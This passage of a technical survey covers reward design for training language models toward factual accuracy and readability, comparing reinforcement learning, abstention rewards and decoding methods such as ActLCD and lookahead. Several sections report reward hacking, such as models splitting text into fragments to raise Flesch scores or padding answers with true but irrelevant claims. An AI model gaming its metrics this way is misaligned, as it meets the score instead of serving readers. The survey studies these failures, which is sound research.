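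## Factual accuracy: the rewards and the measured gains

Training a sampling policy or a value function for factual accuracy requires a number that measures it. Long answers are usually scored claim by claim. A language model splits the text into short claims, so "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes separate claims about her birthplace, birth year and prizes. A search engine or document index finds passages about each claim, a second model decides whether the passages support it, and a program combines the verdicts into a score.

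### Precision, recall and relevance

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. Used alone, it rewards short answers. An answer with 20 claims, 17 of them supported, scores 0.85, while an answer with only four claims, all supported, scores 1.00. Recall divides the number of supported claims by the number a good answer should contain. If that number is 20, recall is 0.85 for the long answer and 0.20 for the short one. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.85 for the long answer and 0.33 for the short one.

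Nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in an open-ended answer, so evaluators usually measure recall against a fixed number of expected facts. Tests on LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, often use 128. A number that high can favor longer, less accurate answers. The answer with 17 correct claims out of 20 has an F1 of 0.23, while an answer with 34 correct claims out of 60 has an F1 of 0.36. A project that wants 300-token summaries should set the number to what fits in 300 tokens. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures recall against a checklist of verified facts that the original model can already express. That suits a frozen model, because it isn't penalized for omitting facts it doesn't know.

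Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoid recall altogether, since dividing by a fixed number can give a value above 1. Their reward for a long answer is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also removes the short answer's advantage. The long answer gets 17/21, or 0.81, and the short one gets 4/5, or 0.80. With λ at 0.1, the second term adds 0.29 for the long answer and 0.16 for the short one.

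B is needed because a claim can be true but irrelevant. In an early run, the team asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so precision and detail were both high.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with the retrieved documents, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This is two to four times faster than checking each claim separately. However, the reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has an 85% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims passes 4% of the time and an answer with four claims passes 52% of the time. The KL penalty has to keep answers from becoming too short, and when the team made it too weak,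 the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. An invented detail also passes if the retrieved documents do not mention the subject, because only contradictions count.

When a system summarises or answers from a supplied document, the reward should measure agreement with that document, even where the document is wrong. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, trained models on 10,000 generated questions, some with passages that contradict common knowledge. The model writes a long answer and then a short one. The short answer earns a point if it matches the known answer exactly. To score the long answer, the program gives it to the model in place of the passage and checks whether the model can still answer the question. This check needs no claim extraction, but it tests only one fact, so the rest of the long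 answer could be invented. The method raised Llama 3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6%. When the team rewarded only the short answers, the models tended to copy phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write long answers.

Each of these rewards gives one score to a whole answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) makes the score more informative by checking each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence and adding the result to the reward for a correct final answer.

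### Rewarding "I don't know"

A short answer can be graded without splitting it into claims, but the grading should separate abstentions from correct and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention such as "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only when p is above 0.5. If abstaining also scored −1, answering would have the higher expected reward whenever p was above zero, so the model should always guess.

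The reward for abstaining works as a dial. If it is a, answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2, which is 0.25 for a = −0.5 and 0.75 for a = 0.5. The results moved in the direction this predicts. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B with all three values, and gave it retrieved documents to answer from:

| Reward for abstaining | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Correct answers |
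|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by about one point. Moving on to 0.5 cut wrong answers by only 3.6 points more and correct answers by six. A medical service might still accept losing that many correct answers to avoid more wrong ones.

The team trained the models with GRPO. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, their rewards are 0 and −1, which normalise to advantages of +1 and −1, so the model learns to abstain. If the group contains one abstention and one correct answer, the abstention gets an advantage of −1, and the model learns to answer. With the two-way reward, an abstention and a wrong answer both earn −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns no preference between them.

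### ActLCD: learning when to contrast layers

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest case of reinforcement learning applied to a decoding decision for factual accuracy. Its method, ActLCD, keeps the language model frozen and learns when to switch on an existing technique called DoLa.

DoLa uses the next-token predictions that a program can read off after every layer of a language model, not only the last. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, compared these predictions in the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B. The prediction kept changing in the late layers when the next word was a name or a date, but had mostly settled by the middle layers for function words. A token whose probability rises sharply in the late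 layers may therefore reflect knowledge that the model retrieves late, while one that was already likely in the early layers may just be part of a common phrase.

DoLa scores each token by log(late probability / early probability). Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia:

| Token | Early layer | Late layer | Ratio | Probability after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.19 |
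| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Melbourne | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Canberra then ranks above Sydney. Nonsensical tokens can also get high ratios, because a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100. DoLa therefore considers only tokens whose late-layer probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Contrasting the layers at every token can do harm where the model only needs to repeat something from the question. ActLCD therefore uses a policy to choose, at each token, between the contrasted scores and ordinary greedy decoding from the last layer. The policy takes the embeddings and logits from several layers as input, so it needs full access to the model. Like a sampling policy, it chooses from a few options at every token, but contrasting the layers can change the ranking of the tokens.

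The training data are recorded texts with a label on every token. GPT-4o received each text with a reference answer and any source documents, and marked the false passages. A matching program then turned the marked passages into token labels. The policy should switch contrast on for the false tokens and leave it off for the rest, with these rewards:

| | Contrast on | Contrast off |
|---|---|---|
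| Token in a false passage | +1 | −5 |
| Any other token | −1 | +2 |

If a token has a probability p of being false, switching on earns an average reward of 2p − 1 and leaving it off earns 2 − 7p. Ignoring later rewards, switching on is better when p is above one third. The team chose the reward values by experiment. With them, the policy's decisions had a precision of 71% and a recall of 91%, compared with 69% and 61% for a default set of rewards.

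Training uses batch-constrained Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings. A Q-function is a value function that also takes an action as input. It estimates the total reward for taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. Its training target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. The maximum is risky with recorded data, because the estimate for an action that the recordings rarely contain may be far too high. Suppose that γ is 0.9, r is 2 and a well-recorded action is worth 10, which gives a target of 11. If the network wrongly values a rare action at 50, the target becomes 47, and the error spreads to earlier states. Zhang's team therefore first trained a network to imitate the labelled actions. The maximum then covers only the actions to which this network gives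 a probability above a threshold.

The reward scores the decision to switch contrast on or off, not the truth of the resulting text. If the model does not know a date, contrast may replace one wrong year with another, but the policy still earns +1 for switching it on. The paper does not describe regenerating any text with the opposite action, so the recordings do not show whether contrast would have corrected a given token or how it would have changed the sentences that followed. In that respect, the training is closer to learning to detect false tokens than to learning from the accuracy of finished answers.

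The team tested five models. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the score below is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers. On LongFact, recall is the number of facts judged true divided by 128. Each arrow points from the result with greedy decoding to the result with ActLCD.

| Model | TruthfulQA, greedy | TruthfulQA, DoLa | TruthfulQA, ActLCD | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact F1 |
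|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 84.7 → 86.6 | 92.4 → 97.4 | 88.4 → 91.7 |
| GLM4 9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 84.2 → 86.4 | 95.8 → 90.0 | 89.6 → 88.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 84.9 → 85.8 | 78.1 → 77.6 | 81.3 → 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.1 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 83.8 → 84.0 | 100.7 → 104.6 | 91.5 → 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 | 44.7 | 50.5 | 81.8 → 83.2 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 81.3 → 83.0 |

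The learned switch accounts for only part of the TruthfulQA gains. DoLa alone gave 12.8 of the 16.8 points for Llama and 13.7 of the 15.3 for Gemma. The switch mattered most for GLM4, where constant contrast made results worse. Multiplying the average truth and informativeness scores also overstates performance, because answers like "I have no comment" count as true but uninformative. In a test of Llama 2 by Wu, Shen and colleagues, 58% of greedy answers were true and 81% were informative, which gives a product of 47%, but only 39% were both.

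On LongFact, precision rose by only 0.2 to 2.2 points on a sample of 120 prompts, with no margins of error given. For GLM4, recall fell by 5.8 points and F1 by 1.5, and an average answer lost about seven true claims and about five false ones. That may suit a cautious service, but it is the same shift towards shorter answers that precision rewards encourage.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers on both benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, it had reference answers. For LongFact, the prompt in the paper's appendix includes a claim and the surrounding text, but no source documents, and instructs the model to judge whether the claim is correct. The precision figures therefore depend on what GPT-4o-mini learned in training. The prompts for labelling false passages also use questions from the test benchmarks, and the paper does not explain how the team kept training and test questions separate.

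A test of whether models invent software packages gives firmer evidence, because a program can check whether a package exists. Nine models recommended packages for Python and JavaScript, giving 18 comparisons between ActLCD and greedy decoding. ActLCD lowered the share of non-existent packages in 17 of them, for example from 23.0% to 16.2% for Llama in Python. The exception was GLM4 in JavaScript, where the share rose from 9.6% to 13.1%.

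Zhang's team also tried replacing the learned policy with a simple rule that contrasted layers when the model's confidence was above a threshold. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, Llama scored between 61.4% and 66.9% with this rule, 67.8% with greedy decoding and 75.3% with ActLCD. The comparison does not include the opposite rule, contrasting layers when the model is uncertain, which seems more natural to try.

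ActLCD takes only 3% to 5% longer per token than DoLa. Compared with greedy decoding, which most users would be switching from, it takes from 7% longer with DeepSeek to 62% longer with GLM4.

### Gains from retraining the weights

Most reinforcement learning for factual accuracy changes the model's weights. Its gains on long answers are much larger than ActLCD's, though the tests differ. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answers, first on selected examples of its own writing and then with GRPO. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

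| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Selected examples only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Examples, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
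| GRPO, all three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest precision, and more detail than most, also produced the answers with the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged them. The model had filled them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by several points but restored the win rate. The team's main model is rewarded for precision and relevance but not for detail. Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator.

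DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, 67.8% against 68.1%, so the main benefit of the more compute-intensive GRPO training was that answers still addressed the question. Accuracy also remained low on hard subjects. In biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still lacked support. No one checked the results by hand, because doing so costs about $4 per response. The reward and the test both used VeriScore, an automatic claim-checking pipeline, though with different models inside it, so some of the gain may come from writing that suits VeriScore.

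The check also has to be fast. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and the team cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors. A sampling policy trained on the same reward would need the same parallel setup, even if its own network were small.

With the all-or-nothing reward, Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward reduced it to 40.6%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. However, the VeriScore reward appears to have lacked the relevance term that protected quality in the experiments on Llama, so the comparison does not show that all-or-nothing rewards are better in general.

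The model improved by leaving out false claims and declining to answer questions it would mostly have got wrong. In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model left out about 16 of its 21 false claims. On PopQA, a set of short questions about less well-known subjects, it abstained 55.2% of the time after training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct answers from about 20% to 18%. When the team made both versions answer every question, the original model got 20.2% right and the trained one 20.6%, so the training had not taught the model more facts.

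*TruthRL* shows the same pattern on four question-answering benchmarks. The figures are averages in percent. The "two-way" reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer, while the "three-way" reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
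| | Two-way | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Two-way | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-way | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Two-way | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Two-way | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
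| | Three-way | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

The two-way reward gave higher accuracy in every setting, while the three-way reward gave fewer wrong answers. Under the three-way reward, however, Qwen declined more than two-thirds of the questions when working from memory. The three-way reward increased correct answers only for Llama with retrieved documents, where better reading could supply facts missing from the weights. Accuracy tests of decoding policies should report correct, wrong and declined answers, because a policy can also reduce errors by making the model answer fewer questions.

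### What sampling can and cannot fix

A wrong answer can come from chance in sampling or from what the model has learned. If the model gives the right date a probability of 0.9, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces a wrong date one time in ten, and greedy decoding removes the error. If the right date has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong date has 0.7, greedy decoding is wrong every time. If the model has never seen the date, no sampling setting helps. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) states that lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect knowledge.

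These effects can cancel out over a whole test. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, with the remaining probability on a single wrong answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gets half the questions right on average. Greedy decoding also gets half right, because it answers all of the first group correctly and none of the second.

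Direct measurements mostly find that temperature has a small effect on accuracy. In *MemoReason* (2026), a study of how models reason over supplied text, OLMo-3-7B answered 69.7% of factual questions correctly at a temperature of 0, 69.4% at 0.5 and 68.8% at 1.0. These differences are well within the margins of error of about two points. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, for every model and dataset tested. That study used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so it measured how easily random sampling makes a model get a known fact wrong. It could not detect cases where a higher temperature turns a wrong answer into a right one.

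*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest measurement, covering 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Roig generated the documents from a database, so a program could score the answers without a judge model. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about two points of overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

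A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and the fewest fabrications in 47%. Roig concludes from the other 53% that a temperature of 0 can increase fabrication for most models. This overstates the case, because it compares one temperature with the best of three others. If temperature made no difference, 0 would come out best only about a quarter of the time. The stronger argument against a temperature of 0 is that, with very long documents, models fell into endless loops at up to 48 times the rate they did at 1.0.

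These results suggest that a policy that sets only temperature and top-p can bring only limited gains in factual accuracy. Within ordinary ranges, the best fixed temperature is seldom more than a few points better than the worst. A per-token policy could gain more by lowering the temperature when generating a date and raising it elsewhere, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

Methods that reorder tokens have more room to improve accuracy, but they too depend on what the model knows. Wu and Shen's team built a decoder that needs no training and favours tokens whose probability rises sharply in the late layers. With Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 39.4% to 61.2%. Much of this gain came from fewer refusals, whose share fell from 20.3% to 5.5%. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test plain knowledge, exact-match accuracy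 rose by only 2.5 and 2.2 points. To explain similarly small gains on another benchmark, the team wrote that decoding methods "can only amplify model's inherent knowledge".

Retraining may differ less from decoding than the size of its gains suggests. Chen, Asai and colleagues maximised the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the same objective that underlies value-guided decoding, and set β to 0.001 for Qwen3-8B. With a pass/fail reward and such a small β, an ideally trained model would give only the original model's passing answers, in their original proportions. A frozen model could in principle produce the same distribution, either by sampling until an answer passes the check or by using an accurate enough value function. The unchanged PopQA score is consistent with this interpretation, but none of these studies tested it, and real training falls well short of the ideal.

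The closest test of that idea on factual errors used image descriptions. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) steered a frozen image-description model with a small learned reward model, using a search over alternative wordings rather than reinforcement learning. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but the share of real objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 51.0% to 48.2%. Errors were most common at the start of each new phrase, which suggests that intervening there might also help a text decoder.

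A team can estimate how much changes to sampling could help before training anything. To find questions beyond a model's knowledge, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and marked the question if none was correct. Even a right answer with a probability of only 1% would appear at least once in 92% of such tests. For the marked questions, the model needs documents or retraining, or it should abstain. When the right answer is the most common one, a lower temperature or a majority vote is enough, and voting reduced Llama's errors on CRAG before any training. A learned decoder could be worth training for the remaining questions, where the right answer turns up but a wrong one is more common.

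## Readability: the rewards and the measured gains

A program can score readability much faster than factual accuracy. It does not have to extract claims or search for evidence, only to count words, sentences and syllables. The best-known formula is the Flesch Reading Ease score, from 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level combines the same two ratios into an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs:

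grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

### What the formulas miss

A 24-word sentence with 36 syllables has a Flesch score of 55.6 and a grade level of 11.5. If a writer splits it into three eight-word sentences and keeps every word, including the hard ones, the score rises by 1.015 × 16, or about 16 points, to 71.8, and the grade level falls to 5.2. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change either number.

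Models trained with reinforcement learning learn this shortcut. In *Keep it Simple* (2021), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues trained GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs, with the Flesch–Kincaid grade as part of the reward. When they left out the part that scored fluency, the model wrote fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". A fluency score can prevent such fragments, but it does not stop a model from splitting text into too many grammatical sentences. Most earlier research had asked people only whether a split text looked simpler. *The Fewer Splits are Better* (2023) describes a study that asked people whether splitting made the text more readable, and concludes that fewer splits are better.

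Eye tracking provides a more direct test. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded 638 adults reading news articles, with each paragraph either original or simplified by language teachers. Simplification saved native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word and other readers about 32. The team checked how well 20 readability measures predicted where reading became easier. All of them did poorly, including the Flesch formulas, commercial systems used in schools and ratings by large language models. Word length, word frequency and surprisal did better, and surprisal was the best predictor overall.

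Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context, so sampling settings affect it directly. In the three-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average surprisal of the sampled token from 1.20 to 0.80 bits, measured against the model's original probabilities. This is a reason to test temperature on real readers, but it is not evidence that a low temperature helps them, because a model that repeats itself also produces very predictable words.

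### Aiming at a reading level

The reward should be highest at a chosen Flesch score and fall on both sides of it, because a specialist and an 11-year-old need different texts. A reward that always grew with the score would also have an absurd optimum, since the highest possible score, 121.2, belongs to a text in which every sentence is a single word of one syllable.

Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, used a bell curve for this purpose:

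R = exp( −(score − target)² / (2 × 10²) )

The width of 10 points is half the span of one of the paper's reading levels, such as middle school (60 to 80). A summary on target earns a reward of 1, while misses of 5, 10, 20 and 40 points earn 0.88, 0.61, 0.14 and 0.0003, respectively.

The reward curve is almost flat far from the target, which can stall training. Moving from 40 points off to 35 raises the reward by only 0.002, while moving from 15 to 10 raises it by 0.28. GRPO would enlarge a small difference within a group of similar answers because it divides by the group's standard deviation. A model trained with PPO, however, should start reasonably close to its target levels.

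A target limits how far the model raises the readability score, but not the method it uses to raise it. With a target of 70, splitting the sentence from the earlier example using only full stops raises the reward from 0.35 to 0.98.

The right target can also depend on how difficult the source text is. Laban's team first set a target drop of four grade levels for every paragraph. They then looked at how professional editors had simplified news stories and found that the editors had lowered the grade level of harder paragraphs more. The rule they fitted sets a drop of 3.1 grades for a paragraph at grade 10 and 5.6 for one at grade 14.

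*RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) reused the bell-curve reward with PPO for plain-language summaries of biomedical papers. The printed formula reverses the curve by subtracting the exponential from 1, so a summary on target gets a reward of zero and the worst misses get a reward near 1. The code may differ from the paper. The average grade level fell only slightly, from 12.84 without reinforcement learning to 12.70 with it, while AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, fell from 72.0 to 69.9. The abstract's "20% increase in readability scores" comes from a comparison with a prompted Gemini model, which wrote at grade 16.

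### Reinforcement learning compared with lookahead decoding

Ribeiro's study is the most direct comparison between training a model for readability and controlling readability during decoding. Its three main methods all use Flan-T5-Large, a Google model from 2022, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

The team first fine-tuned a model on instructions such as "with a readability level of 62", where the number was the reference summary's actual score. They then trained this model further with reinforcement learning. The program picks a target at random, the model writes a summary, the bell curve turns the summary's Flesch score into a reward, and PPO updates the model's weights.

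The lookahead version leaves the fine-tuned model frozen and involves no reinforcement learning. For each candidate token, the model drafts the next 20 tokens, and the program measures how readable the summary would be with them. It then chooses the token with the highest value of

log p(token) + w × (1 − |score − target|)

where w is 25. Suppose that the program rescales Flesch scores to run from 0 to 1. "Commenced" has a log-probability of −0.5 and leads to a draft 12 points off target, while "began" has −1.5 and leads to a draft 5 points off. The totals are 21.5 and 22.25, so the program writes "began", even though the model considers it 2.7 times less likely. Unlike a value function, lookahead drafts some of the text that follows and measures it.

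The table gives the average distance between the requested and measured Flesch scores, and the correlation between the requested score and the scores from three formulas. The Gunning fog and Coleman–Liau indices give lower values to easier text, so their correlations should be negative.

| Method | Distance | Flesch | Gunning fog | Coleman–Liau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 24.2 | 0.24 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
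| GPT-3.5, best of three | 18.4 | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Instructions | 15.1 | 0.62 | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Instructions and reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 0.74 | −0.42 | −0.72 |
| Instructions and lookahead | 4.5 | 0.95 | −0.67 | −0.88 |

Lookahead was by far the most precise, but it had the advantage of being able to use the test formula while writing each summary. The retrained model had to reach the target without it. The other two indices are only weak confirmation because they also depend on sentence length and word length.

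Crowdworkers also compared three summaries of the same article at a time and picked the most and least readable, or the most and least informative. The team turned 1,000 comparisons for each quality into ratings that start at 25, like chess ratings. Most ratings have a standard deviation between 2.1 and 2.5. FactCC automatically checks a summary against the article.

| Method | Requested score | Measured score | Readability rating | Informativeness rating | FactCC |
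|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 90 | 67.6 | 33.4 | 21.2 | 0.63 |
| | 70 | 57.7 | 23.3 | 29.0 | 0.65 |
| | 50 | 48.4 | 22.8 | 31.9 | 0.66 |
| | 30 | 41.1 | 25.4 | 24.6 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 77.8 | 34.7 | 7.9 | 0.58 |
| | 70 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| | 50 | 53.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 | 0.64 |
| | 30 | 43.8 | 30.0 | 26.1 | 0.62 |
| Lookahead | 90 | 83.2 | 30.4 | 16.3 | 0.54 |
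| | 70 | 67.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 0.59 |
| | 50 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 0.59 |
| | 30 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 25.8 | 0.54 |

People's readability ratings do not closely follow the Flesch formula. At a requested score of 90, lookahead beat plain instructions by almost 16 Flesch points, but people rated its summaries slightly less readable, though that difference was within the noise. Reinforcement learning raised the readability ratings at the other three levels, including 30, where the summaries were supposed to be hard to read. It did more to make summaries easier in general than to teach the model to follow the requested level. Its easiest summaries were also by far the least informative.

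Lookahead's precision came with the lowest FactCC score at every level. Reinforcement learning also caused errors. One article reported that Barcelona had beaten Real Madrid at basketball and that Brazil had beaten Chile at football in London's Emirates Stadium. The retrained model's summary wrongly placed the basketball match at the Emirates.

Drafting 20 tokens for every candidate at every step multiplies the computation by at least 20. Drafting only three tokens was slightly less precise, with an average distance of 6.1 instead of 4.5. The retrained model needs no drafts. Taking the best of three ordinary summaries improved GPT-3.5 by more than reinforcement learning improved Flan-T5, and it requires no training.

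Both models are now very old. Developers today would usually start by asking a general-purpose model for a reading level, but this is imprecise too. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer health questions at grade 6. Across four types of question, GPT-4o's answers averaged between grades 4.3 and 5.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's between 7.7 and 9.4. In a separate test, four models wrote harder text when asked for a higher grade, but the text was consistently below the grade requested. Newer models may do better. For finer control, researchers now mostly retrain instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using rewards based on more than a readability formula.

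### Training for a reading level in 2026

Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to simplify Wikipedia articles for learners of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Their method, Re-RIGHT, uses GRPO with eight answers per prompt and a weighted sum of three rewards:

- **Vocabulary** (weight 2): the share of content words at or below the learner's level, minus the same share for the original text. The levels come from word lists for language exams, with 43,786 entries in all.
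- **Meaning** (weight 1): for each original sentence, a small model checks whether it implies the matching part of the simplified text and the reverse. The sentence scores 1 if both hold, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. Up to four simple sentences can match one original sentence.
- **Coherence** (weight 1): a larger language model rates how natural the text is, and the program subtracts a little for copying difficult words.

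The English levels come from the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. These are the English results in percent, where "easy levels" means A1 and A2.

| Method | Vocabulary | Vocabulary, easy levels | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 58.3 | 28.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 72.6 | 50.4 | 75.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FUDGE decoding | 74.2 | 53.4 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
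| GPT-5.2, prompted | 71.0 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 77.7 | 59.1 | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| Re-RIGHT | 81.6 | 66.9 | 80.8 | 82.9 |

The gains over prompting the same model were larger in the other three languages, at 15 to 25 points of vocabulary. The decoding baseline gained little, but it was a weak version of token guidance because it used a rule based on the candidate token and the five tokens before it, rather than a trained predictor of the finished text. A learned value function might have done much better.

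Even 66.9% is low for a beginner. Jeong's team cite research showing that learners need to know 95% to 98% of the words in a text to read it comfortably. If half the words were content words and a reader knew all the rest, 66.9% would mean knowing about 83% of all words.

Removing rewards one at a time showed what each of them prevented. These are averages over all four languages:

| Rewards | Vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence |
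|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without meaning | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without coherence | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

In both cases the vocabulary score went up and the quality that no reward protected collapsed. The team used no human readers, and it measured vocabulary and meaning with the same tools that supplied the rewards.

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) had fewer tools available for Catalan. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* based its reward on SARI, which compares the words a simplification adds, keeps and deletes with those in a reference simplification. Their 7-billion-parameter model often failed to stop writing, and the extra text tended to raise SARI because some of it happened to match the reference. They therefore multiplied the reward by a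 penalty for any output more than five words longer than the reference. For example, if the reference has 20 words, a 30-word output keeps 14% of its reward. They also subtracted 0.5 for copying the source.

During GRPO training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%. On a Catalan benchmark of expert-simplified texts, SARI rose from 43.31 to 44.50 after training on English examples, a small but statistically significant gain. Training on machine-translated Catalan or Spanish examples did not change the score significantly. Each result comes from a single run, and people did not rate the texts. Because SARI is also known to agree poorly with human judgment, the clearest benefit is the drop in overlong outputs.

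Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) did include human evaluation in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*. An 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model wrote up to seven simplifications of each text at a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.9. A scoring model estimated the CEFR level of each simplification, and the team paired one close to the requested level with one further from it. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, which is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

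Accuracy depended heavily on how the training pairs were chosen. At level B1 (intermediate), the untrained model hit the requested level for 73.7% of science texts. When the preferred answer was always the most complex candidate, accuracy fell to 9.8%, because the model learned to write above the level. The best version used rejected answers that were too hard in some pairs and too easy in others. It hit the requested level for 87.15% of all test texts, as measured by the same scorer used to choose the training pairs. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did much worse.

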